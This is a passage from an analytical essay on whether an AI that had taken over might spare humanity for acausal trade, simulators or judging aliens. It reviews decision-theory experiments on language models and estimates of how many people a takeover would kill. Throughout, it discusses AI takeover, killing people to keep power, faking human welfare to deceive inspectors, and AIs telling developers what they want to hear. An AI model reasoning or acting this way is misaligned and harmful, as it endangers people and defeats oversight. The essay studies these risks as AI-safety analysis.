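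A more generous AI would be easier to distinguish from an untrustworthy one. *Message to Any Future AI* suggests giving humanity a millionth of the AI's resources, which for an AI with one galaxy would be the energy of about 100,000 stars. An untrustworthy AI would find this harder to justify than a month's delay, though it might still give that much if it expected to gain enough from being trusted.

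### Would anyone apply the test?

Aliens could judge an AI by many things besides how it treated its makers. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) gives some reasons to think powerful civilizations might share standards of conduct. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. They could be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. They might agree on norms because advanced societies develop similar values, or because they find ways to coordinate despite their differences.

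Bostrom says such a host could influence places it doesn't control by making its own actions depend on how it predicts others will act, which resembles acausal trade. A young civilization might also physically meet an older one later, which gives it an ordinary reason to behave well now. He argues that people should build superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", meaning one that respects the host's norms, cooperates and doesn't insist too hard on its own preferences.

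This gives only limited support to the hope that an AI would spare people to please aliens it expects to meet. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, but he relies largely on simulators, other universes and the likelihood that space is immense or infinite. An AI from Earth could never travel to most of those beings. He says the observable universe may contain other civilizations, but that this is far from certain and arguably not even likely.

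He also doesn't propose a norm against killing one's makers. He expects the host to care more about whether a new AI is cooperative, which may depend on its decision theory and on how easily its goals can be satisfied. An AI that killed eight billion people to save a month might look greedy. But Bostrom considers the possibility that the host consists mostly of AIs whose makers failed at alignment. If such failures usually produced the same goal, those AIs might prefer humanity to fail too. They would be unlikely to punish a newcomer for doing what they had done. Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If so, an AI from Earth could expect to meet some neighbours that came from alignment failures and some that didn't.

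*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 critique, distinguishes norms, which last because several parties expect one another to follow them, from domination, where a rule holds only because the strongest party can easily impose it. The critique proposes a few norms that might suit very different civilizations, such as giving some weight to every being whose welfare matters and avoiding irreversible destruction of value. Both would count against exterminating a species. However, it says these norms would probably appeal only to reflective, cooperative agents who care about what happens across the universe, and a misaligned AI's neighbours may not be like that.

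An AI's treatment of humans may also matter too little to affect its relations with aliens. Australia and Japan have quarrelled over whaling, but neither chooses its allies mainly by how they treat whales. Aliens deciding whether to trust an AI would have more pressing evidence, such as whether it had tried to seize their galaxies.

### Asking aliens to judge

One proposal is for people to try to set up the test themselves, by using existing radio transmitters, such as those of NASA's Deep Space Network, to warn aliens that Earth may soon produce a dangerous superintelligence. The message would tell them never to run code sent from Earth until they had verified who controlled the planet. It would also ask them to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, and promise that humans would do the same for any AI the aliens built.

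The proposal is meant mainly to influence the AI on Earth. A defender of the idea compared it to shouting through an open window that a man in the room is about to kill you, when neither of you knows whether the police are outside. To keep the AI uncertain, the transmitters might point at the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away. The AI would have to wait some five million years before it could conclude from silence that nobody there had heard.

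Critics doubt that aliens would hear such a broadcast. A signal that distant aliens could detect would take enormous energy. Old civilizations with probes near Earth would already know what was happening here, so the message would matter only to aliens who were far away or not very advanced. An AI capable of taking over could also work out for itself that aliens might judge it. The broadcast would affect the AI's reasoning only if the AI thought the message had changed what some alien knew or intended to do.

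The promise to return the favour is weak as well. If the AI takes over, the people who made the promise can't keep it. If people keep control, aliens who received the warning may distrust every later message from Earth.

### What could a stranger check?

Aliens would probably meet the AI at the edge of its territory, hundreds of millions of light years from Earth. *What can we say about the cosmic host* points out that the aliens would have trouble verifying what happens deep inside that territory, so norms that arise through contact may cover only what both sides can check at the border.

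Light from Earth would reach the border with the aliens before the AI did. If the border is 400 million light years away and the AI's ships travel at 80% of the speed of light, light from the time of the takeover arrives 100 million years ahead of them (ignoring the expansion of space). But an AI could keep Earth's broadcasts going after everyone was dead. Miller and colleagues suggest that aliens who had recorded earlier signals, or who were already watching Earth, might tell real survivors from humans the AI had made later. Even real survivors could mislead the aliens if the AI had altered their brains to make them smile and praise it.

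If an AI can fake human welfare more easily than it can provide it, it has reason to fake it. Aliens who realize this will ignore the evidence, and then the AI gains nothing by treating people well, even if it can prove nothing else about itself. An AI that had spared people could invite inspectors and keep durable records, but the inspectors might not arrive for half a billion years. Fakery is less of a problem for a sale, because a buyer can examine the scans before paying, though it still couldn't easily tell whether the AI had edited them.

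Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs may have better ways to establish trust than sparing humans. They might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. If the aliens could check an AI's trustworthiness directly, the fact that it had spared humans would be poor evidence by comparison.

An AI might refuse to let aliens inspect its mind, since that would expose its weaknesses to strangers who might be stronger and better at deception. It would then want other evidence of its good character, such as having spared people. That is a fair argument, but the two sides would have hundreds of millions of years to develop safer methods of inspection. A stronger reason to spare people is that the AI has to decide in its first months or years, before it knows whether those methods will work.

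An AI could spare people to sell them to aliens, or to earn a good reputation with aliens, without letting them live well. It may worry that free humans would build a rival AI or side with the aliens, and could reduce that risk by confining people and banning most technology. If it kept a population at bare subsistence, with no say in anything, it would still have humans to sell or show to visitors. A commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* worried that arguments of this kind might replace the risk of extinction with a risk of great suffering. If the AI kept people in misery for hundreds of millions of years while it waited for aliens, a quick death might have been better for them.

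## Would an AI reason in the way these bargains need?

A bargain can serve an AI's aims and still fail because the AI doesn't reason in the way the bargain requires. An AI that uses causal decision theory turns down the trade between branches, however much the survivors offer. An AI that cares only about the next hour doesn't care about meeting aliens 500 million years from now.

| Bargain | Decision theory needed | What the AI has to believe | What it has to care about |
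|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between branches | Evidential, functional or updateless | Survivors have enough weight, and can predict what it does | Branches it will never see |
| Simulation bargain | Any | It may well be in a simulation whose makers reward sparing people | Something the simulators can give it |
| Meeting aliens | Any | Contact is likely enough, and the aliens will care how it treated people | The very distant future |

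The simulation bargain can work even on an AI that wants something quite narrow, such as survival or a high reward signal, because whoever runs the simulation can provide it.

### Does success select for acausal reasoning?

Some writers expect capable agents to end up using evidential or functional decision theory because agents that do so get better results. DiGiovanni (2023) disputes this in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, although he is sympathetic to taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

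The argument for convergence starts from the claim that problems like Newcomb's are common. They include any case in which a choice is correlated with the outcome other than through its physical effects. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* suggests that voting may be the most realistic example, since a large electorate probably contains people who think much as you do. Soares argues that such problems are everywhere because people constantly leak information about how they make decisions, and others act on it.

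He also gives an example in which acausal reasoning makes money. A market will offer Alice and Bob one of two trades, each equally likely. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other the amounts are reversed. They can't make side payments. If both accept whichever trade comes up, each gains about $500,000 on average, but if each refuses to lose a dollar, neither gains anything.

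Even an agent that follows causal decision theory might want to change how it decides. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, the coin-toss puzzle from the dispute over insurance, a predictor pays the agent $10,000 on heads if it expects the agent to pay $100 on tails. An agent that knows about the game in advance gains $4,950 on average by binding itself to pay, because doing so causes the predictor to expect payment. A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay concluded that causal agents will either turn themselves into something like functional decision theorists or end up with fewer resources.

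DiGiovanni answers that this confuses two meanings of "winning". One-boxers do better if you judge agents by expected payoff given their choice, but that is the evidential theory's own standard. For selection to favour them, they would have to end up with more money, power or copies of themselves. A causal agent can get the same practical advantages by making commitments in advance, for purely causal reasons.

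In his account, an agent benefits when others observe it and treat it better as a result. But an agent in a one-off counterfactual mugging, with the coin already on tails and no earlier chance to commit, just loses $100 by paying. If anything, selection works against agents that pay in such cases.

The trade between branches is mostly of this one-off kind. The survivors deliver their side of the trade in their own branch, so an AI that spares its makers gains no power over its rivals in this one. A causal AI that rewrote itself to be trustworthy would then have reason to keep its bargains with aliens who inspect it later, but not with survivors in a branch that had already split off. If it bound itself before the split, both branches would contain the commitment, and the survivors could read it. The pressure against sparing its makers is also weak, since a month's delay hardly matters unless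 a rival is close behind.

DiGiovanni also doubts that everyday life contains many problems like Newcomb's. One of Soares's examples is a job candidate whose confident manner impresses the interviewer. A candidate who will act boldly tends to have that manner from the start, so the bold act and the good impression go together. But resolving beforehand to be bold causes the confident manner, so a causal theorist would also resolve to be bold. And a candidate who already feels shy can't undo the first impression by choosing boldness now. Philosophers call this sort of reply the tickle defence. Once you know your own inclinations, you learn little more from your choice about what they have already caused.

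AIs also don't need acausal reasoning to cooperate with each other. A program can cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defect otherwise. Two agents that reason causally can both gain from running such a program if they can read each other's code. Agents in separate branches can't read each other's code, and endorsing the same theory isn't enough for them to cooperate. They may model the problem differently or notice different evidence, and then little can be inferred about one agent's choice from the other's.

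I find DiGiovanni's reply convincing as an answer to the claim that competition will force AIs to reason acausally.

This doesn't show that AIs will reason causally. As another commenter pointed out, an AI may have no settled decision theory until it works one out, and the first it reaches could be close to functional decision theory. Language models learn from human writing, which contains arguments for all of these theories, and experiments can partly tell us how the models respond to those arguments.

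### What language models answer

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed multiverse-wide cooperation, and his colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. The questions test a model's skill at working out what a given theory recommends in a story, and also its attitude, meaning what it would do itself or which theory it finds more convincing. They tested models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Attitudes varied widely, but the more skilled models tended to give more evidential answers.

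Newer models continue the trend. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found it again when testing Claude Opus 4.7. Among Anthropic's models, the correlation between skill and avoiding causal answers is 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. It is about 0.8 across all the models tested and only about 0.55 among OpenAI's.

Nobody knows what causes this pattern. Anthropic's main models fall in almost the same order by release date as by skill, so the cause could be something else that changed over time, such as more training on forums where functional decision theory is popular. The questions also rarely separate the evidential theory from the functional one. When researchers asked outright which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose the functional theory all 100 times. But in another test, Fable's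 choice in Newcomb's problem changed with the wording. It took both boxes under the ordinary wording and one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

Kundu and colleagues tested choices as well as opinions by having nine models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. They told each player how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then went back to defecting at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

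Some of the models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. With similarity *s*, cooperating gives 2*s* − 1 points on average and defecting gives 2(1 − *s*), so cooperating is better once *s* exceeds 75%. The models more often assumed that a player who didn't copy them would defect. Defecting then always gives 0, so cooperating is better once *s* exceeds 50%.

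The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and seldom about the good of both players. This is encouraging because the bargains have to work on an AI that doesn't care about people. Other results are less encouraging. Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores that were pure noise, and three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players.

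An AI considering distant survivors would have no similarity score to rely on, so it would have to judge for itself how its choice is linked to the choices of agents it has never observed. When the models had to judge similarity by reading each other's reasoning, they consistently rated themselves as very similar and cooperated more reliably. We don't know whether a far more careful reasoner would give such high ratings.

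### Training can push the other way

Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, can favour causal reasoning. DiGiovanni cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about methods that learn how much reward each action tends to bring. Under some assumptions, these methods can settle only on a choice that still looks best once the agent expects to make it. In Newcomb's problem that means taking both boxes, because an agent that reliably takes one box will find the million there and can then learn that taking the other box as well brings an extra $1,000.

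A 2026 experiment with the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 produced a similar effect. Researchers trained it on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, mostly with the payoffs in the example above. They scored each attempt by how many points it would earn on average against the other attempts in its group, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If 90% of the attempts cooperate, a cooperator earns 0.8 points and a defector earns 1.8. Training therefore rewards defection, even though attempts earn nothing when the whole group defects.

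The training also made Kimi 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is the correct theory, and about 32% of its purely evidential answers on the attitude questions became causal, even though none of the training prompts mentioned decision theory. Companies are unlikely to train their models on exactly this game. The effect may be much weaker in ordinary training with several agents, and developers could probably train it away.

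### From test answers to conduct in power

A system's behaviour in tests can fit several explanations that imply different behaviour later. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a model might cooperate with its twin because it follows evidential decision theory, or because it has read that cooperating is the clever answer to a well-known puzzle. Its behaviour in a game played for points would look the same either way, but only the first explanation gives much reason to expect the AI to give up part of a galaxy.

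The AI that takes over may also differ from the one that was tested. Redwood Research warns that an AI's motives could change while it is in use, for example when it reflects on what it wants in circumstances unlike its training. Its views on decision theory could change too. A misaligned AI that wants its developers' approval has a further reason to give the answers it thinks they prefer.

### Would rewards from far away matter?

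Whether an AI would reason this way depends largely on the aims training gives it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes AIs that want influence through being deployed, or something closely tied to it such as reward, from schemers, which want influence to achieve some further goal. A schemer's goal might extend across the universe, but an AI that wants a high score on its current task may not care about next year, let alone other branches.

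In a February 2026 essay, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research asked how such an AI would treat outside offers. Whoever eventually holds power could reward past actions that had helped them, or reward the AI in a simulation. Redwood Research considers it plausible, but quite uncertain, that AIs would act because they expect such rewards.

If it is right, the effect could harm people before it helped them. An AI that expected humans to stay in charge would have reason to help its developers, but one that expected other AIs to win might help them take over in the hope of a later reward.

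But short-sighted aims may not last. Redwood Research thinks that an AI instance with a long-term goal has reason to pass it on to other instances, while one that wants reward now has little reason to protect its motives. Long-term goals might therefore have spread widely by the time AIs ruled. That would strengthen the incentive to please aliens. It would do less to encourage trade between branches, because an AI can plan for billions of years in its own universe and still not care about any other branch.

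Developers have good reason to make AIs ignore outside offers. Redwood Research suggests trying to train AIs to respond only to incentives from their developers, so that nobody else can bribe them into helping with a takeover. If the training worked, it would make a takeover less likely. But it might work only partly, leaving an AI that no longer obeyed its developers and still ignored offers from anyone else. Survivors and simulators could then offer nothing that would persuade it to spare anyone.

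## How far do these bargains change what a takeover would cost?

In September 2025 Ryan Greenblatt estimated, step by step, how many people a takeover would kill. His estimate was that about half of the people alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. Redwood Research's notes use these figures. Bargains affect one step of his calculation, so it gives a rough idea of how many lives depend on them.

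### Greenblatt's calculation

People could die because industrial growth ruins the planet, because AIs actively want them dead, or because killing helps AIs take and keep power. Greenblatt estimates each cause separately.

For industrial growth, he thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough at about 20%, since the AIs might be impatient, stuck in a race with each other, or never get around to it. That leaves

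0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

which he rounds to 70%. But there is also perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care far more, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources, and this would override most of those failures. He therefore lowers the chance of failure to 15%, which gives 0.85 × 0.85 = 72%. AIs that don't want rapid growth at all improve the odds a little more. He ends with a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

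AIs might want to harm people in particular because people feature heavily in their training. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that thought about its aims would probably settle on ones less specific than the state of the humans now alive.

| Cause | Chance of many deaths | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% | 15% | 30% |
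| AIs that want people dead | 8% | 4% | not given |
| The takeover itself, if growth doesn't cause extinction | not given | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | not given | about 25% | about 50% |

The chance of avoiding extinction from all three causes is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%. Greenblatt rounds the remaining 22% chance of extinction up to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half.

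Extinction here means that the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years. People also count as dead if an AI changes them into very different people without their informed consent, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of it.

In a later comment, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of all people to about 35%.

### How much of this comes from bargains?

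The 85% covers every motive for keeping people alive, including the AI's own kindness, compensation from other branches, possible simulators and aliens it might meet. Greenblatt's calculation doesn't separate them, so we can't credit the lower death toll to bargains alone. When a reader of Redwood Research's notes asked how much of the motive came from trade, Greenblatt guessed 60%, with the other 40% coming from the AI's own preferences, but said he didn't really know. Trade here includes ordinary sales to aliens.

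Greenblatt also told another reader that the chance of an AI being slightly kind on its own was at least 50%, which lets us roughly estimate what trade adds. With kindness alone at 50% and the same 15% chance of failure, the motive would exist and be enough in about 43% of cases instead of 72%. The chance that industrial growth kills most people would then roughly double, and average deaths from that cause would rise from 30% to about 50% of people. Combined with the other two causes, a takeover would kill about 65% of people instead of 50%. So on his original figures, bargains of all kinds would save at most about 15% of the people alive, or 1.2 billion.

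His later comment gives trade a larger part. He puts the chance that an AI cares enough by itself at 35%. He thinks trade would give it enough reason in 75% of cases, provided that it cares about acausal trade and nobody pays more for a different outcome. Let *w* be the chance that both conditions hold. If kindness and trade are independent, the chance that at least one of them provides a motive is

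1 − 0.65 × (1 − 0.75*w*)

This is 84% if *w* is 1, close to the original 85%. It falls to 59% if *w* is one half and 40% if *w* is one tenth, where bargains add only five percentage points to the effect of the AI's own kindness. Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether AIs would reason acausally and care about places they can't reach. The two motives also aren't independent. Greenblatt agrees that if humans, on reflection, wouldn't bother to rescue others, this would be evidence both that the AI wouldn't be kind and that nobody would exist to compensate it.

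### Why other estimates differ

The commenter who gave the alien routes 5% to 10% gave only 1% to the AI's own caring and 1% to trade with other branches, for a total of about 7% to 12%. If the figure were 10% rather than Greenblatt's 85%, industrial growth would kill most people about nine times out of ten.

This commenter gives the branches so little because human failure was probably close to inevitable, leaving few survivors to trade with the AI. The commenter gives caring 1% because making an AI that still cares about people once it is superintelligent would take so much success at alignment that there would probably be no takeover. A half-successful attempt would more likely produce an AI that runs crude simulated humans who praise its work all day.

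Greenblatt answers that some respect for what existing beings want could arise without much effort, as it did in humans. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly suggests that training on human writing might leave AIs about as concerned for humanity as people would be for a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't let such a civilization die out if saving it were safe and required almost no resources. If so, an AI could easily care this much about humanity and still want to take over. The commenter's argument works only if a little concern is nearly as hard to instil as full alignment.

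Christiano's estimate is close to Greenblatt's. Christiano gives a 50% chance that a takeover kills most people, and his estimate of the average share of people killed is also near 50%. He thinks decision-theoretic reasons for sparing people, such as acausal trade and evidential cooperation, matter more than an AI being kind for its own sake, but he doesn't estimate their effect separately.

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt's notes, expects outcomes to cluster at the extremes. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence wipes out humanity or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, a 63% chance that it kills under 1% of people, and an 8% chance of anything in between. These figures include futures with no takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die.

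Levin argues that people would fight back if they saw the oceans about to boil, so either they would stop the AI early or it would have a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids hold deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. He compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because few crashes have the right force to kill half of the passengers.

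The 89% suggests that nearly all of his low-death cases are ones without a takeover, and that he gives very little probability to a takeover that spares most people. If takeovers make up the other 37% of cases, and those in the middle group kill half of humanity on average, expected deaths are (29 + 4)/37, or 89%.

Greenblatt's 50% is an average over very different outcomes, so it doesn't require many cases in which half of humanity dies. His larger disagreement with Levin is over whether AIs could win without provoking a fight to the death. Greenblatt thinks they often could. If Levin is right that they couldn't, a motive just strong enough to make an AI wait a month would rarely save anyone. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate so carefully. Current systems that defy people often do so in a confused or openly malicious state, and an AI in that state might not weigh the offer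 at all.

Soares disagrees with Greenblatt partly about what counts as surviving. In his response to the notes, he doubted that a sale to aliens was more than 50% likely, and expected most versions of it to involve a step that most people would call death. He also thought any weak concern for humans would probably become distorted, so that the AI would most want to keep something other than existing people. He expects oblivion but doesn't claim high confidence. He has said he hasn't thought much about whether oblivion, an alien zoo or a spare asteroid is most likely, because losing the rest of the universe matters far more to him.

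### What is survival worth?

Suppose a takeover would kill everyone, and the AI would do nothing valuable with the space it took. Suppose also that a bargain would save everyone and leave them a billionth of the reachable universe, or about 20 galaxies. For someone who values resources in proportion to their amount, the bargain would recover a billionth of what the takeover would have destroyed. For someone who cares only about the people now alive, it could recover nearly all of it.

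People may keep much less than the AI gives up. An AI that waits a month before expanding may lose up to a billionth of its resources, but those resources drift out of reach rather than going to anyone. People might be left with only the Sun, which is at most one part in 10²¹ of the stars that Ord counts. That would still be plenty for those now alive. Divided among 8 billion people, the Sun's output would give each person more than 2,000 times the power that all of humanity uses today.

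The table compares what different people would recover, using Bostrom's figures of about 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with a well-behaved one. For a view that puts a ceiling on value, it uses the earlier toy formula, in which *R* galaxies give *R*/(*R* + 1) of all possible value.

| What the bargain leaves people | Value in proportion to resources | Value with a ceiling | Years of life for people now alive |
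|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun, and ordinary lifespans | 10⁻²¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3% |
| The Sun, and 1,400 years each | 10⁻²¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 100% |
| 20 galaxies, and 1,400 years each | 10⁻⁹ | 95% | 100% |

The middle column shows that this kind of view is sensitive to how much people receive. Twenty galaxies are nearly as good as 20 billion, but one star is worth almost nothing. Under a different formula, with a ceiling that a single solar system could nearly reach, receiving only the Sun would also be a good outcome.

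The figures in the last column depend on the AI sharing its medicine. Without it, people would live out ordinary lives and recover only 3% of the years they would have had under a well-behaved superintelligence, though they would lose nothing compared with a world that never built one. The figures also depend on a year under AI rule being as good as any other. Somebody who thinks it would be 80% as good should multiply them by 0.8. One reader of Redwood Research's notes thought many religious people would prefer a quick death to being uploaded and sold to an alien zoo, and for them that kind of survival would recover nothing.

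Suppose a bargain has only a 15% chance of making the difference between everyone dying and everyone surviving with 20 galaxies. The expected gain is 1.2 billion lives and three galaxies out of 20 billion. Which of these seems more important depends on one's moral view.

One commenter on Soares's 2022 argument would choose a guaranteed utopia for 100 million people, including the commenter's loved ones, over a 99% chance of human extinction and a 1% chance of any outcome, however good. Another objected that this confuses whether you would enjoy meeting people with whether it is good that they exist. You would presumably still mind if a stranger on a planet you could never reach were being tortured. The first commenter replied that someone can care about strangers impartially without caring twice as much about twice as many of them.

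### Does the death toll matter to decisions?

Redwood Research says that, on typical worldviews, whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90% shouldn't change anyone's actions much. This is plausible for people who care mostly about the reachable universe, since they lose nearly all of it in both cases. Christiano similarly thinks that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of death is about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance of death.

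It is less plausible for someone who cares only about their own lifespan. In Bostrom's simplest model, such a person favours launching superintelligence as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. If half of all people would instead survive a takeover and live ordinary lives, the threshold rises only to 98.6%. But if the survivors would live 1,400 years, the average person would get 700 years even if a takeover were certain, compared with 40 if nobody ever builds superintelligence. Such a person would then favour launching it however likely a takeover was.

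A critic of Christiano worried that people who hear that a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone may imagine that the other 50% is a small utopia, and decide that the gamble is better than dying of old age. This reasoning compares a takeover only with never building superintelligence. Waiting until developers could build it safely might give many of the same people 1,400 years without a takeover. The reasoning also leaves out what an AI might do to survivors.

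### What bargains leave untouched

A payment just large enough to offset a month's delay won't stop an AI from killing people if that helps it win. Suppose killing most people would raise its chance of success by one percentage point. Sparing them would then reduce its expected resources by about 1%. To offset this loss under the price condition for trade between branches, survivors would have to give 9% of everything they own if their branches make up a tenth of the total. If their branches make up a thousandth, they would have to give ten times what they own.

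Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill fewer people than many of his readers do, partly because human coups usually kill a small share of a country's population. One reader pointed out that coup leaders want people to rule and a country they can trade with, while an AI may need neither. Greenblatt replied that mass killing could still provoke a stronger response, and that an AI that is steadily gaining power might do better to wait. In *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which AIs take over gradually, killing people at the end hardly improves the AIs' prospects. Sparing people may also help an AI keep human allies for a while.

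Another reader worried that an AI could start a nuclear war, perhaps by faking launch orders, and then rebuild with robots. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill under a quarter of humanity, and the reader accepted that their higher figure was out of date. Mass killing would be more likely with several rival AIs, since only one of them would have to benefit from it.

These bargains might also come too late for some people. An AI might understand acausal trade only after it had killed people to take over, though before its factories ruined the planet. A later offer couldn't bring those people back unless the AI had stored them as uploads.

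Survival would not restore self-government either. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) counts a takeover as a catastrophe, even if nobody dies, if people permanently lose control of their future or lose so much say over their lives that they can't flourish. Matolcsi's terms would leave people free on Earth but with no say over anything beyond it. A human-controlled AI might not give most people much say either. The same paper warns that it could give a few people unparalleled power over everyone else. Someone who expects that kind of rule without a takeover would see a takeover as a smaller loss of freedom.

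### Bargains that do harm

The same openness to outside offers could make an AI treat people worse, for example if someone offered it something in return for threatening them. Greenblatt thinks it unclear why anyone would bother to threaten people with so little power, but he doesn't rule it out. His death count for a takeover also leaves out some outcomes that are as bad as death or worse, so fewer deaths doesn't always mean a better result.

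Even a small risk of outcomes worse than everyone dying could cancel the benefit of these bargains. If they save 15% of people on average but also create a 1.5% chance of an outcome ten times as bad as everyone dying, they have no net expected benefit for the people they are meant to help.

Christiano's critic also argued that if an AI would spend a trillionth of its resources on respecting weaker beings, it might spend another trillionth on enjoying its enemies' suffering or exercising power over them. The critic thought they might, for selfish reasons, prefer that a misaligned AI kill everyone. Christiano expects spite to be much rarer in trained AIs than in humans because training gives them little reason to develop it. He also doubts that misaligned AI accounts for most of the risk of extreme suffering. His reply is stronger against spite than against paid threats, since an AI could carry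 out a threat without wanting to hurt anyone.

Some of the harm falls on survivors in other branches, who have to give up galaxies for the rescue proposed in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Suppose survivors make up a tenth of the branches and sparing people loses the AI 20 galaxies. The survivors then give up 180 galaxies in each successful branch, or an average of 18 across all branches. If people in each doomed branch received 20 galaxies, their gain would also average 18 across all branches, and the gain and loss would cancel. If the AI instead loses the 20 galaxies to delay and leaves people only the Sun, humanity is about 18 galaxies poorer on average.

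Someone who values resources in proportion to their quantity therefore doesn't even recover the billionth if humans are the ones giving up resources. For someone who cares about the people now alive, giving up 180 galaxies out of 20 billion is a small loss if it saves everyone in nine tenths of the branches. Soares suggests that survivors who want to rescue people might do better to buy the stored minds of dead aliens from the AIs they meet at the edge of their territory, and give those aliens somewhere to live.

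## How much weight do such speculative arguments deserve?

Nobody has observed an alien civilization, a simulator or another branch of history, so the case for letting them influence a decision rests mostly on reasoning. The possible stakes are enormous, and some philosophers think they should influence even people who doubt the reasoning. Their critics think people talk themselves into mistakes by giving large stakes this much influence.

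### The evidentialist's wager

Someone who thinks causal decision theory is probably right may still have reason to act as if it were wrong. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prizes are doses of a cure for a fatal disease. Box A holds one dose. Box B holds ten if a predictor expected the player to take only that box, and none otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only box B saves an expected 9.9 lives according to evidential decision theory, while taking both saves 1.1. Taking both boxes therefore loses 8.8 expected lives if the evidential theory is right, whereas taking only box B loses one life if the causal theory is right.

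Suppose the player has 99% confidence in the causal theory and 1% in the evidential theory. Weighted by confidence, the evidential stakes are 0.088 lives and the causal stakes are 0.99, so the player should take both boxes. But a large universe or a long human future probably contains many other people who reason in a similar way and face similar choices. The player's choice is evidence about theirs, which raises the stakes on the evidential theory but not on the causal theory, because the player can't affect what those people choose.

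The link to each of these people can be very weak. If taking one box makes it only one percentage point more likely that each of them does the same, each adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives. The evidential stakes have to reach 99 lives to outweigh the causal ones, and 1,025 such people are enough:

8.8 + 1,025 × 0.088 = 99

For comparison, the paper cites Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives.

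The wager assumes that people should hedge, weighting each decision theory by both their confidence in it and what is at stake if it is right. MacAskill and colleagues defend hedging with a story in which a player, before choosing a box, can pay $5 to read a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. A player who follows either theory without hedging shouldn't buy the book, since they already know which box to choose. Yet refusing to spend $5 when up to ten lives depend on the answer seems reckless.

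Hedging has its own problem, though, because someone who is unsure which decision theory is right should presumably also be unsure how to hedge between them, then how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on forever. One alternative is to follow whichever theory seems most likely and ignore the rest. MacAskill and colleagues call it an open question whether people ought to hedge, and argue only that if they ought to, they should generally follow the evidential theory.

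Another worry is that some distant people may tend to do the opposite of what the player does. If they outnumbered the people who choose alike, the evidential theory would recommend taking both boxes, and the player should still follow that theory. The causal theory would determine the player's choice only if the two groups almost exactly balanced, which would be a striking coincidence.

The wager also applies only to altruists, or at least to people who care about what happens far away. A player who wants a cure for their own child gains nothing when players elsewhere get cures. So in judging a takeover, the wager matters much more for the fate of distant galaxies than for the deaths of people now alive.

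Riché applies the same reasoning to alien settlement in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. In the invented example used earlier, the recovered share is about 3% if you ignore copies of humanity and 87% if you count them. Someone who hedges with 1% credence in the evidential theory gets 24%. That example assumes a crowded universe has 1,000 times as many copies, and with a million times as many, the same 1% credence gives 90%. The result depends heavily on the number of copies, which nobody knows.

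Riché goes further and suggests wagering that our decisions are correlated with those of everyone who shapes an expanding civilization, because such actors probably far outnumber humanity's exact copies. This raises the stakes again but requires a much more doubtful kind of correlation.

An AI could hedge too. Suppose it gives the evidential theory 1% credence and thinks that a million similar AIs, in branches of equal weight, will choose as it does. Suppose also that survivors give each of these AIs what it loses by sparing people, plus a hundredth of that loss. The total gain is 10,000 times what one AI loses, or 100 times after weighting by the 1%. The causal theory counts only the AI's own loss, which is much smaller, so an AI that hedged would spare people. It could do so without believing the evidential theory, but only if it cared about branches it can never see.

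### Pascal's mugging

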